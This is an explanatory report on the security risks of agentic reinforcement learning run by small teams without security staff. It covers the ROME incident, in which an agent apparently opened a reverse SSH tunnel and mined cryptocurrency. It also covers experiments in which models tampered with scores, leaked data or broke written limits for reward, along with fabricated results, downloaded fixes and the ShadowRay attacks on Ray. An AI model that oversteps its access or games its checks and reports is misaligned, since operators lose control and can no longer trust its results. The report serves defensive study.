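# Safety risks when small teams run agentic reinforcement learning without dedicated security staff

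## How agentic reinforcement learning works and who runs it

In agentic reinforcement learning, developers give a language model a task and some tools, usually a command line and a file editor, let it work for many steps, and reward it according to the outcome. Each round of training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. The method grew out of a simpler one, in which the model writes a single answer to a mathematics problem and a program checks it. In the agentic version, the model runs commands on a real computer while it is still learning.

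A few years ago, agentic reinforcement learning was work for large laboratories. Open-source frameworks have since made it practical for university groups, startups and individual practitioners. The risks arise because these teams often have no security staff, yet they operate networked servers and run untrusted code on them, sometimes hundreds of thousands of times in one training run.

### The training loop

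Training starts from tasks. In software engineering, a task consists of a bug description, a copy of the code containing the bug, the software needed to run that code, and a test suite. Together with the model's tools, these make up the environment. The model attempts each task several times. Each complete attempt, including all its tool calls, is called a rollout or, in many papers, a trajectory.

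During a rollout, the model writes a command and a program executes it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent with a limit of 50 turns. The agent's average number of turns rose from 18 to 25 as training progressed.

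A verifier, usually the test suite, then scores the rollout. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at a large operation, in the sandbox service that Amazon built for its own training runs. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts the agent's changes to the code, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. Nothing else the agent altered in the first sandbox is carried over.

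The trainer uses the scores to update the model's weights, then sends the new weights to the servers that generate the next rollouts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs), treats this transfer as a separate stage of the algorithm. If the transfer fails, the servers keep generating from an old model, and the training statistics don't show the failure. After each successful transfer, the next rollouts come from a slightly changed model, so an inspection at step 50 describes a different model from the one in use at step 300.

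The most common rule for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group, and A_i is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the text the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. A cap keeps each update small. Verma gives a typical band of about 20 per cent around the old probability of each token, or word fragment. Text returned by the tools is left out of the update because the model did not write it.

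Suppose the model makes eight rollouts of one task, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If one rollout passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If seven pass, each of the seven gets only +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The rule therefore reinforces rare successes on difficult tasks most strongly. The formula doesn't account for how a rollout earned its score, so if the one passing rollout also read a file of credentials or altered a test (a case of reward hacking), the update strengthens those commands along with the useful ones.

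Variants change the size of the training update more than its direction. Cao and colleagues compare each rollout with the average of the others and leave out the division by the standard deviation. In Microsoft's *Agent Lightning*, a separate module estimates how much each call to the model contributed to the outcome and gives each call its own reward, but these rewards still depend on the final score.

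Generating rollouts takes up most of the training time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open libraries, gives the example of a training step with 64 tasks and eight rollouts of each. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 32,000 tokens per rollout, one H100 GPU needs about 3.7 hours to generate the text for that step. All 16 libraries have therefore adopted the same design, in which one group of GPUs generates rollouts continuously while another trains on the finished ones. This saves money but leaves no natural pause in the run for a person to look at what the agent has been doing.

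### The parts of the stack

A typical open stack has half a dozen parts. The security exposure of each depends on whether it runs code that the model wrote and whether it listens on the network, meaning it accepts connections from other programs. Some of the listening parts offer a control interface, a network address through which someone can submit jobs, load weights or manage servers.

| Part | Typical software | Runs model-written code? | Listens on the network? |
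|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Ray | Not by design, but it runs any job submitted to it | Yes, for jobs and for its dashboard |
| Inference server | vLLM, SGLang | No, it only generates the text of the commands | Yes |
| Trainer | PyTorch FSDP, DeepSpeed, Megatron | Only if the scoring function runs inside it | Yes, when it exchanges weights with other processes |
| Sandbox service | Docker, Daytona, Modal, ROCK | Yes | Yes, to receive commands |
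| Reward server | A test suite or a Python function | Yes, whenever the tests load the model's changes | Often |
| Experiment log | Weights & Biases, MLflow, TensorBoard | No | Local dashboards listen; hosted ones receive data from the cluster |

Eight of the 16 libraries in the Hugging Face survey depend on Ray, a general system for spreading work over many machines. Ray includes its own scheduler, data store and dashboard. It is designed to run other people's code, so anyone who can submit a job to it can run programs on the cluster without exploiting a flaw in the usual sense.

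The scoring function is easier to overlook. rLLM, a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, lets a team write this function, called a verifier, in ordinary Python. The introductory example only compares two strings, but a verifier for a coding task has to execute the model's program. If the verifier runs the program directly, the program has all the permissions of the verifier's process, which may include access to the model's weights.

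Agentic training also adds components that listen for network connections. Each has a good engineering reason, but somebody has to protect it. When a model only answers questions, the framework can generate text inside the training program. A separate server works better for an agent that alternates between thinking and tool calls. Verl's developers gave this reason for moving rollout generation to a server in version 0.6.0 of their framework, which has the most followers of any such framework on the code-hosting site GitHub. rLLM adds a gateway between the agent and the model that records every call.

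### How widely teams use the frameworks

Different kinds of organizations develop the frameworks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains TRL. ByteDance started verl, and SkyRL comes from Berkeley and the company Anyscale. Alibaba publishes ROLL for training and ROCK for managing sandboxes. Prime Intellect, a startup, develops prime-rl together with verifiers, a library for building environments. OpenRLHF is one of the oldest frameworks. Microsoft's Agent Lightning adds training to agents that a team has already built.

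*Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) gives counts of GitHub stars, which users give to projects as bookmarks, from September 2025. For comparison, *Keep the Tokens Flowing* and Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) give figures for March 2026, and *TRL v1.0* includes monthly downloads.

| Framework | First release | Stars, Sept. 2025 | Stars, March 2026 | Monthly downloads, March 2026 |
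|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | Nov. 2024 | 12,900 | 20,200 | 101,600 |
| TRL | Jan. 2023 | 15,300 | 17,800 | 3.0 million |
| OpenRLHF | July 2023 | 7,800 | 9,200 | 3,600 |
| ROLL | May 2025 | 1,900 | 2,900 | no figure |
| SkyRL | May 2025 | 800 | 1,700 | no figure |
| prime-rl | no figure | no figure | 1,200 | no figure |

These numbers show growth, but they don't reliably measure how many teams there are. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, and people star projects they never run. OpenRLHF has more than half as many stars as TRL but about a thousandth of its downloads. Many people also use TRL without doing any reinforcement learning. The number of small groups currently training agents is unknown.

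The maintainers of verl name universities (Tsinghua, Berkeley, the University of Hong Kong), small companies such as All Hands AI, and large ones such as Amazon, LinkedIn and Microsoft Research among its users. They also list more than 70 projects that build on verl, including rLLM and Agent Lightning. SkyRL also began as a layer on top of verl when Cao, Hegde and colleagues launched it in May 2025. By contrast, *How to read an RL framework without believing its README* (2026) was written by a practitioner who was only just finishing a first pass through the concepts and planned to begin with verifiers and prime-rl.

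Hugging Face reports that Unsloth and Axolotl, two tools with thousands of users between them, build directly on TRL, so a changed default in TRL immediately became a problem for those users. A safer default would spread the same way, so a few maintainers can reach teams that have no security adviser.

The frameworks differ in how much infrastructure a team must operate. In the comparison that accompanies TRL's release, Hugging Face rates the infrastructure burden of TRL, its own framework, as low because it can run on a single GPU. It rates the burden of OpenRLHF and prime-rl as high, and that of verl as very high because verl needs both Ray and a separate engine for rollouts. Although Hugging Face is rating its own product against competitors, the underlying facts are not in dispute, and a higher rating generally means more servers to secure.

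### Hardware and cost

The smallest projects need little hardware, data or code. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter search agent using an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory and an H100 with 80 GB. According to Neurohive's *Microsoft releases Agent Lightning v1.0 for training agents inside their own harness*, researchers at Microsoft and three universities raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software, from 41.8 to 56.4 per cent. They needed 6,000 training examples and a framework of about 3,500 lines of code.

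Larger models cost considerably more to train. Cao and colleagues trained a model of 32 billion parameters on 16 H100s, with 64 tasks per step and eight rollouts of each task. After 125 steps, its score on the same test had risen from 24.4 to 39.4 per cent. The run used 4,601 H100-hours, while DeepSWE, an earlier model of the same size, took 9,180. At an assumed rental price of three dollars per H100-hour, the two runs would cost about $14,000 and $28,000, excluding the salary of anyone hired to look after the machines. A funded startup or a research grant could cover either amount.

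Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as the GPUs, even though Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Poor isolation of the agent is therefore more likely to result from a lack of knowledge or time to set it up well than from a wish to save money.

Hosted services take over part of the work. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker accepts training instructions over the internet and runs the model on its own hardware. Fireworks offers a comparable platform, and rLLM can switch to either with one setting. *Modern Post-Training* (Brown, 2026) explains that Prime Intellect sells hosted training, inference and sandboxes together. When a team rents its training, the provider operates the scheduler, the inference server and the transfer of weights, and has to defend those interfaces. The team keeps its account keys, tasks and verifier,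 and unless it also rents sandboxes, it still runs the agent's code on its own machines. Hosted training therefore removes much of the exposure to outsiders but leaves the danger from the agent roughly unchanged.

Amazon's team started with a hosted sandbox but dropped it because it came in only one size, didn't accept custom task images, and allowed only 1,000 simultaneous sessions by default. A small team would rarely reach the session limit, but many coding tasks need custom images.

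### An example team

Consider a team of three people who want to train a coding model of about eight billion parameters. They rent one node, meaning one server, with eight H100s. Each step uses 64 tasks with eight rollouts of each, and the run lasts 400 steps:

64 × 8 × 400 = 204,800 rollouts

The team is invented, but it uses the same batch as Cao and colleagues and about three times as many rollouts. It needs a smaller model because, at the speed of the 32-billion-parameter run, 204,800 rollouts would occupy eight GPUs for roughly eleven weeks. With a small model, the speeds in the Hugging Face survey suggest about three days of pure generation if four of the GPUs generate and rollouts are long. Commands, tests and interruptions add time, so a week is a reasonable guess for the whole run. At the price assumed above, that costs about $4,000.

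The team cannot read everything its agent does. At one minute per rollout, three people working full time would need about 28 weeks to read that one week's records. Most of the rollouts will also run at night or on the weekend.

Space on the node is another constraint. Amazon's standard sandbox has two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, so running 512 at once would require 1,024 virtual processors and 4 TiB of memory, more than a GPU node normally offers. But Yan and colleagues found that a sample of 198 sandboxes used, on average, only 10.5 per cent of the reserved processor time and 1.9 per cent of the reserved memory. The team will therefore be tempted to pack many small sandboxes onto the node it already pays for. If it does, the agent's code will run on the same machine as the trainer, the saved copies of the model (checkpoints), the experiment log and any keys the three people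 have left there.

### Two sources of danger

The team faces two kinds of threat. The first comes from outsiders, who may want to use the GPUs or steal the weights or the keys to other accounts. They can get in through an exposed control interface, a known flaw in old software, or a tampered package or checkpoint. These are ordinary computer security problems, and a security team has routines for them. It lists every network address that accepts connections, puts those addresses on a private network and requires a login, installs updates, limits and replaces keys, reads the logs, and checks where software comes from. The files of verl 0.9.1, for instance, have no provenance record, which is a verifiable statement of how and where they were built. A specialist would notice this and pin a known copy, although the missing record does not make the package suspect.

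The second source is the agent itself, which does not need to break in because the team already lets it run commands. It can cause harm without malice, since an update based only on the score can strengthen a harmful shortcut as readily as a useful one. The result can be unprompted misbehaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised action during training that nobody told the agent to take. A security team would treat the model's code like any unknown program. It would run the code in a sandbox that contains no keys, block outbound traffic (connections started from inside) except to a few approved destinations, keep the verifier and the logs beyond the agent's reach, and name a person who may stop the run.

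Yan and colleagues trust the trainer, the graders and the cluster's controls, but not the code their models write or other teams' programs on the same machines. Yet the sandboxes in their early deployments accepted commands without authentication, and in a live check an unrelated program on the cluster ran commands inside them. Such a program could have changed the reward by altering files in a grading sandbox. The team fixed this by giving each sandbox its own access token and restricting which machines could connect. Its engineers thought to run that check, which a team of three under deadline pressure may never get around to doing.

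An unauthenticated interface is open to an intruder who has reached the internal network, and the agent's code starts out on that network. A firewall around the example team's node would keep outsiders away from Ray and the inference server, but it would not stop a command from a sandbox on the same machine. Requiring a login on the interfaces helps against both the intruder and the agent, provided the agent cannot read the credentials.

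## Judging how likely an agent is to misbehave in training

How much effort a small team should put into containing its agent depends on how often agents do harm that nobody asked for. The evidence on this is thin: one serious incident at a large company (its cause is still disputed), two experiments that deliberately set up the conditions for misbehaviour, and a few reports of ordinary cheating.

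### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a group of Alibaba teams, describes a coding agent called ROME and the software behind it, including ROLL and ROCK. ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at any time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Its total size is close to that of the model Cao and colleagues trained.

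Early one morning, the ROME team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, though the training curves had shown no sign of a problem. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations.

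The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, either a misconfigured outbound traffic rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The engineers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system records and rollout logs. The abnormal traffic consistently coincided with rollouts in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model's logs for those rollouts contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

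In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine makes the connection and an outside machine can then send traffic back through it, so a firewall that screens only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used GPUs reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

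The team describes these acts as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. In writing on AI safety, an instrumental step usually serves a further goal, and the textbook example is acquiring money or computing power. But the team names no such goal and quotes none of the model's reasoning. The published account therefore does not support The Block's statement that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The update rule could explain part of what happened. It reinforces even the useless commands in a successful rollout, so it could make mining more frequent once it had occurred, though it would not explain the first time.

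ROCK is supposed to restrict each sandbox's network access with a separate policy. The account of the incident does not explain how the tunnel got past that policy, or whether the policy was active. A rule that blocked all outbound traffic except to approved addresses would probably have stopped both the tunnel and the mining traffic, whoever or whatever started them. The team responded mainly by creating training examples in which ordinary tasks contain security traps, paired with solutions that avoid them. The team also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

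### The dispute over the cause

The incident became widely known through news reports and posts such as *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*. Readers of that post objected to the words "confirmed" and "instrumental", and several proposed other explanations.

The most familiar explanation is an intruder. Trend Micro, a security company, has described attackers who removed the security software from Alibaba Cloud servers and installed mining programs on them. A reverse tunnel also suits an intruder better than an agent, which is already inside and has little use for a way in. The main argument against this explanation is the timing, since an intruder working to a separate schedule would not be active only while the agent was executing code.

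A malicious software package fits the timing much better. Coding agents install packages constantly, and hidden code in a package can run as soon as the agent installs or loads it. The bad traffic would then begin during a tool call, and the logs would show the call that led to it, as the team reports. PyPI (2026), the main public source of Python packages, reported that a malicious release of a package called telnyx was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes before quarantine. Training systems can start thousands of rollouts in that time. The telnyx attack came after the ROME report, so it shows only that this kind of attack is realistic. However, a package that PyPI removes within hours could cause trouble across several runs only if it survived somewhere else, such as in a stored sandbox image or a company's internal copy of PyPI.

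It is unclear which model opened the tunnel. The team says the incident happened "during iterative RL optimization" and mentions reinforcement learning logs, which suggests it was ROME. But the passage is in the part of the report about preparing data, and it begins with the generation of example rollouts. The team also used stronger models to generate these, including Claude and a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. If one of those models opened the tunnel, ROME's rewards did not cause it.

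Readers of the forum post also quoted a follow-up message that they attributed to Alibaba. According to the message, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario." If that is accurate, a model did start the miner, but the act looks more like a poor approach to a security exercise than an attempt to gain resources. The message does not mention the tunnel, and it fits poorly with the original report, which describes real GPU capacity diverted from training.

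A few records would settle most of this.

| Evidence | If the model wrote the commands | If a package contained hidden code | If an intruder was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of the tool calls | They include the tunnel and the miner | They include only a normal installation or import | They include neither |
| Process that opened the connection | A command or script from the agent | Code from the package | A process unrelated to the rollout |
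| Owner of the outside server and the mining account | Perhaps a public service, or an address copied from a tutorial | An attacker, probably with other victims | An attacker, probably with other victims |
| Repeat of the task with the same checkpoint and clean packages | The traffic returns in some attempts | The traffic stops | The result does not depend on the packages |

The outside server is especially informative because a reverse tunnel works only if a machine at the other end accepts the connection, and a model in training does not normally have such a machine. The team has published no logs, commands or addresses, and its summary of the tool calls is too general to distinguish the first explanation from the second. Axios and The Block asked for comment and received no immediate answer.

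The alerts matched the rollouts, which makes an independent intruder unlikely, but a malicious package could still have caused them. This possibility hardly affects how a team should set up its network, because either way, code that the agent started reached the internet from a training server. It matters a great deal for estimating how often models misbehave, because if a package was responsible, the best-known example of unprompted misbehaviour in training was not misbehaviour by the model.

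### Experiments with a planted motive

Controlled experiments avoid the uncertainty about who acted. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, roughly the range a small team can afford. They counted a model twice if it could work with or without a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The models trained on TACO, a public collection of programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote a Python program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed the tests.

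The problems were harmless, and the researchers changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each problem. They wrote 108 system prompts by hand, 36 for each of three levels of autonomy. At level 1 the prompt asks for a harmful act. At level 2 it hints at a method. At level 3 it gives only background information, such as that a file records the model's accuracy and that developers will abandon a weak model. At each level, a third of the prompts appeal to self-interest, a third to a conflict of goals, and a third to sympathy for a person.

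One level 3 prompt introduces a developer called Danny, who needs a recorded score of at least 0.9 to find a better job. Qwen3-14B solved the programming problem and added a few lines that overwrote Danny's results file with 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues looked for ten kinds of harm, including altered metrics, deleted model files, exhausted memory and data sent to outside servers. They counted a run as risky if any of its programs contained one of these harms. Each run lasted at most 20 updates and ended early if the checks found a harm. The table gives the average across the ten kinds, in per cent.

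| Model | Level 1: instruction | Level 2: hint | Level 3: background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 72.2 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

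The 74.4 per cent figure for Llama is the share of runs, rather than programs, that were risky. If each item in a batch is one program, twenty updates with a batch of 32 make 640 programs per run. If every program had the same independent chance of harm, a chance of about 0.2 per cent would be enough to make 74.4 per cent of runs risky. The true chance surely varied from prompt to prompt, but the rate for single programs could still be low.

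At the other end of the table, the 3.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode comes from one of the 36 prompts, which exhausted the memory. The researchers ran each prompt once with the reasoning models because of the cost, and three times with the others. They inspected the outputs and found that the reasoning models concentrated on the programming problem and largely ignored the system prompt.

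That protection disappeared at level 4, where the model worked as an agent with a command line and the researchers moved the planted text from the system prompt to a file next to the problem. With the level 3 texts, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode now misbehaved in 84.2 per cent of runs and Qwen3-8B in 69.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their environment. However, their set-up exaggerates the effect, because the agent was partly following instructions. They named the file "important_msg.txt" and told the agent not to miss anything important and to consider everything it found.

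At level 5, the background information was in the model's earlier training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on 100 documents, some of which contained facts about a fictional company and its model. During reinforcement learning, the prompt gave only the names of the company and the model. No harmful acts occurred when 10 per cent of the documents contained the planted facts. At 30 per cent, harmful acts occurred only when the researchers had rewritten the facts as ordinary text, such as company news, and the rate of harmful acts reached 100 per cent in three of the four scenarios. The researchers consider this route plausible but probably rare at present.

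Planted prompts measure what a model does once it has both a motive and a target. The chance that an ordinary run goes wrong in this way also depends on how often its tasks supply both, which the study does not estimate. Some of the level 3 prompts are less neutral than the label suggests. Danny ends his message by wishing that someone would help him, and another prompt includes a remark that the model should perhaps do something for a competitor. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect such acts to occur "only sporadically" under current practice.

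The study is more useful for showing that small, freely available models will add harmful code to a correct solution when the surrounding text gives them a reason. Real repositories contain plenty of text that nobody wrote for an agent, such as complaints in bug reports or notes about files to delete. A team can search its task files for such passages before training.

Because the runs were so short, the results mostly reflect how the models behaved before training had changed them much. In one longer test, with 60 updates and a prompt that asked Llama to leak data, the share of harmful programs fell quickly and then stayed low but above zero. Llama often wrote the harmful code instead of the solution, failed the tests and lost the reward. The share rose when the researchers added a second reward for following the system prompt, which is unsurprising because the model that awarded it was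 instructed to give top marks only to programs that performed the harmful act the prompt asked for.

### When breaking a limit earns more

In that test the harmful act usually cost the model its reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied the opposite case, in which the model can do well within the stated limits but earns more by breaking them:

best reward within the limits < best reward outside the limits

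In one type of task, the agent completes jobs by computing on its own machine or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send, but the software does not enforce the limit, and extra requests produce more real, correct work. In another type, the agent repairs a program and publishes a test report. It can get a high score by publishing an old report that no longer applies.

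Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, rewarding only the task score. He counted a violation as profitable if it earned more than any permitted strategy could have.

| Task | Profitable violations before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and report | 1 of 48 attempts | 48 of 48 |
| Dividing a limited budget | 10 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Outside requests, nine cases with none at first | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

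The last row is the most worrying for a team that tests its model before training and finds no violations. Shen selected those nine cases because no violation had appeared in them, so chance could explain a small increase, but not one from 0 to 32.

GRPO helps explain the speed. If one rollout breaks the limit and the rest of its group earn the same lower reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of its lead. The rollout gets the same large advantage whether it leads by a lot or a little, so even a modest incentive can strongly reinforce breaking the limit.

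In Shen's experiment, training led to frequent violations even when only a quarter of the tasks rewarded them. After the same amount of training, the violation rate on the outside-request task was 18.8 per cent with this mixed set and 81.3 per cent with a set in which every task rewarded violations. When training on the mixed set continued to 128 updates, the rate rose to 97.9 per cent. That run used 2,048 rollouts, a hundredth of the number planned by the example team of three.

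The usual measures of progress would not have revealed the problem on the outside-request task. When the agent had permission for every request, useful work rose from 0.83 to nearly 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. The score on the repair task was also misleading, because it approached its maximum while real repair work fell from 0.93 to 0.21, even with full permission.

These results are good evidence that reward can teach a model to ignore a written limit, and a simple penalty for violations reduced the effect. But they come from one small model and from tasks that Shen built so that the reward conflicted with the limit. Nobody knows what share of the tasks in a typical open collection contain such a conflict, and Shen did not test shares below a quarter. The experiment also has little bearing on acts that earn no reward, such as mining cryptocurrency for a stranger.

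### Reports from universities and startups

Accounts of real training runs mostly describe cheating. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives two examples from the run in which Microsoft and three universities trained an agent to repair software. The agent searched the code's history for the official fix and downloaded the fixed source code from GitHub. The researchers then disabled the Git commands and hid the history. No one had forbidden the downloads, and they harmed nobody, but the agent had learned to use an open network connection for something its developers did not intend.

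*Tmax* (2026), an open recipe for training agents that work on a command line, reports a "light check" of the finished nine-billion-parameter model on a standard test. The check found two clear cases of misbehavior. In one, the agent read a secret key directly instead of working it out, after calling this cheating in its reasoning. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and made up the results. Both attempts scored zero. These cases show what the model was capable of after training, but they don't show how it behaved during the training run.

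No university group or startup appears to have published a case of an agent attacking other systems, mining or tunnelling during training. Large companies developed both ROME and the agents in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

This lack of reports could mean that serious incidents are rare. ROME trained on more than a million recorded rollouts, and even there the violations were intermittent. Most open runs are much smaller and give their agents fewer chances to misbehave.

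Under-reporting is at least as plausible. The ROME team learned of its problem from a managed firewall, which many small teams do not have. Without it, the team might have mistaken the mining for a slow training run and not noticed the tunnel. Even detected incidents may go unpublished, because a startup has little to gain from announcing that its servers mined cryptocurrency, and a research group may never write up a failed run.

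Even a published incident can go largely unnoticed for months. The ROME report appeared in December 2025, but its passage about the incident attracted wide attention only in March 2026, when the founder of another AI company posted it on social media. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated the same week as that post. Part of the entry's explanation concerns an unrelated lawsuit over a chatbot, which suggests that the database draws on press articles rather than technical reports. A lack of entries about small teams is therefore weak evidence that they have had no incidents.

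### What raises or lowers the risk of a run

Model size is a poor guide to how likely an agent is to misbehave. In the level 3 tests, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 29.2, 21.7 and 25.6 per cent, while Llama, with 8 billion, scored 74.4 per cent. Model family made a larger difference than size. Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues taught models to refuse harmful requests, risky acts fell sharply in two Qwen3 models but barely changed in Llama.

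Larger models may still be more dangerous because they might be able to combine harm with a working solution. Llama often did not, so its harmful programs failed the tests. If a more capable model's harmful programs passed, the tests would no longer discourage the harm. Shen trained only one model, so his results don't show whether the effect of reward on violations is stronger in larger models.

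The type of task matters mainly because of the shortcuts it offers. An agent repairing bugs from public repositories may be able to look up the answer, and a task with a budget or a reporting rule can reward the agent for ignoring it. Security exercises deserve particular caution, and a team can leave them out of its first runs. If the follow-up message about ROME is accurate, the agent started a cryptocurrency miner because its task was about suspicious processes.

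Tool access limits how much damage an agent can do. A model that can only submit a program to run without a network connection can waste memory or alter files within its reach. A command line also lets it explore and act on what it finds over many steps, and an internet connection lets it download solutions or malicious packages and open tunnels. Access to GPUs makes cryptocurrency mining worthwhile. The example team runs its sandboxes on the same node as its GPUs, but it can start them without GPU access, since the code an agent runs to fix a bug rarely needs a GPU.

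Longer training can raise or lower the risk. It tends to make harmful acts rarer when they interfere with the solution, as in the 60-update test with Llama, and more common when they raise the score. An act that doesn't affect the score, as may have been true of the mining, can persist by accident. The example team's 400 updates are three times as many as Shen's mixed run needed to reach 97.9 per cent, so a clean inspection in the first hour is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on the last day.

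If this team trains on bugs from public repositories and gives its agent internet access, it should expect the agent to find and download solutions. It should also expect the agent to violate any written limit that reduces its reward. The agent is much less likely to open a network tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, though the published evidence is not enough to estimate how likely. Blocking outbound traffic would reduce all of these risks except violations inside the sandbox, and would reduce risk more than switching to a smaller model.

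## Securing the cluster against outside attackers

There is far more evidence about outside attackers than about misbehaving agents, because security companies continuously scan the internet and publish what they find. Almost all of this evidence concerns AI infrastructure in general. A scan shows that a server is reachable, but seldom who owns it or whether anyone uses it to train agents.

### Security habits in AI teams

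Intruder, a security company, looked up web addresses that begin with words such as "ai" or "llm" and scanned about a million services behind them. Many appeared to be fresh installations with no login. The researchers read the source code of the software involved and found that authentication was off by default. The scan shows that the problem is common, but it can't give a reliable overall rate because choosing servers by name skews the sample.

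The number of visible servers is also growing. According to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, the internet-mapping company Censys found 294,000 public addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Cybersecurity Dive dates the newer figure to early 2026. Some of these tools presumably require a login, and not every public address is a mistake.

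In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) investigated attacks on Ray, the scheduler that half of the open training libraries depend on. On machines that attackers had already taken over, they found cloud credentials and other secrets in the code, command lines and environment variables of running programs, including the root password of a production database in one case. They say many of the exposed Ray servers belong to startups and research labs, but they give no breakdown and do not report on small training teams specifically.

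There is less evidence on shared accounts and late patching. Ray has no separate permissions for the developers who use a cluster, and they all log in with the same secret, so a team that relies on this login has a shared account by design. In August 2026, attackers were still exploiting a Ray flaw for which a fix had been available for nearly nine months.

No comparable figures exist for teams that train agents, but there is little reason to expect them to do better. They rent machines for a week or two, and researchers rather than security staff set them up in a hurry.

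### Why Ray accepted jobs from anyone

Until November 2025, open-source Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach its dashboard could submit a job. Security researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023 (CVE-2023-48022), but Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed that it was one.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) gives two reasons for not building a login into Ray. First, Ray's purpose is to run other people's code, so an attacker who can send requests to the dashboard can already run programs through it and gains nothing by exploiting a flaw. The protection therefore has to come from the network outside the cluster. Second, Anyscale feared that a built-in login would provide "the facade of security" and that people would stop protecting the network properly.

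The first argument describes Ray accurately. Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", according to its *Security* page, and a login doesn't change what an authorized user can do. The second argument now looks weak, because it assumes that users without a login will build a secure network instead, and later attacks showed that many had neither. Anyscale conceded in 2023 that a login could be useful as an extra layer. Ray added one two years later, in version 2.52.0 (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*).

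OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, was still labeled "disputed" in October 2026. Anyscale doesn't regard the open job interface as a bug, so no release counts as the fix, and a team that only installs updates can remain exposed even with the newest version.

### The ShadowRay 2.0 attacks

In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of the security company Oligo found a group taking over Ray clusters on several continents. The group called itself IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. It searched the internet for Ray dashboards that accepted jobs and submitted its own. Ray's scheduler then spread the attackers' program to every machine in the cluster, as it would a training job.

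The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency, and they looked for clusters with A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour. They also copied database passwords and used the captured machines to attack websites and find more Ray clusters. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another victim's server gave access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets, though Lumelsky and Elbaz do not show that anyone copied it.

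Closing the attackers' accounts achieved little. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software, but five days later they had an account on GitHub. GitHub closed it on 17 November, and they had a new one within two hours.

Oligo sells protection against such attacks, but its evidence for the break-ins is strong, because the researchers could read the attackers' jobs in the victims' dashboards. Some of the article's other conclusions are weaker, such as the claim that the attackers used AI to write their programs, which rests on the style of the code and its comments.

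A firewall rule blocking outside access to the dashboard would have kept attackers from getting in this way. Requiring a login would have too, but Ray didn't add one until the end of that month. Keeping passwords and cloud keys off the machines would have reduced the damage but not protected the models, source code and data stored there.

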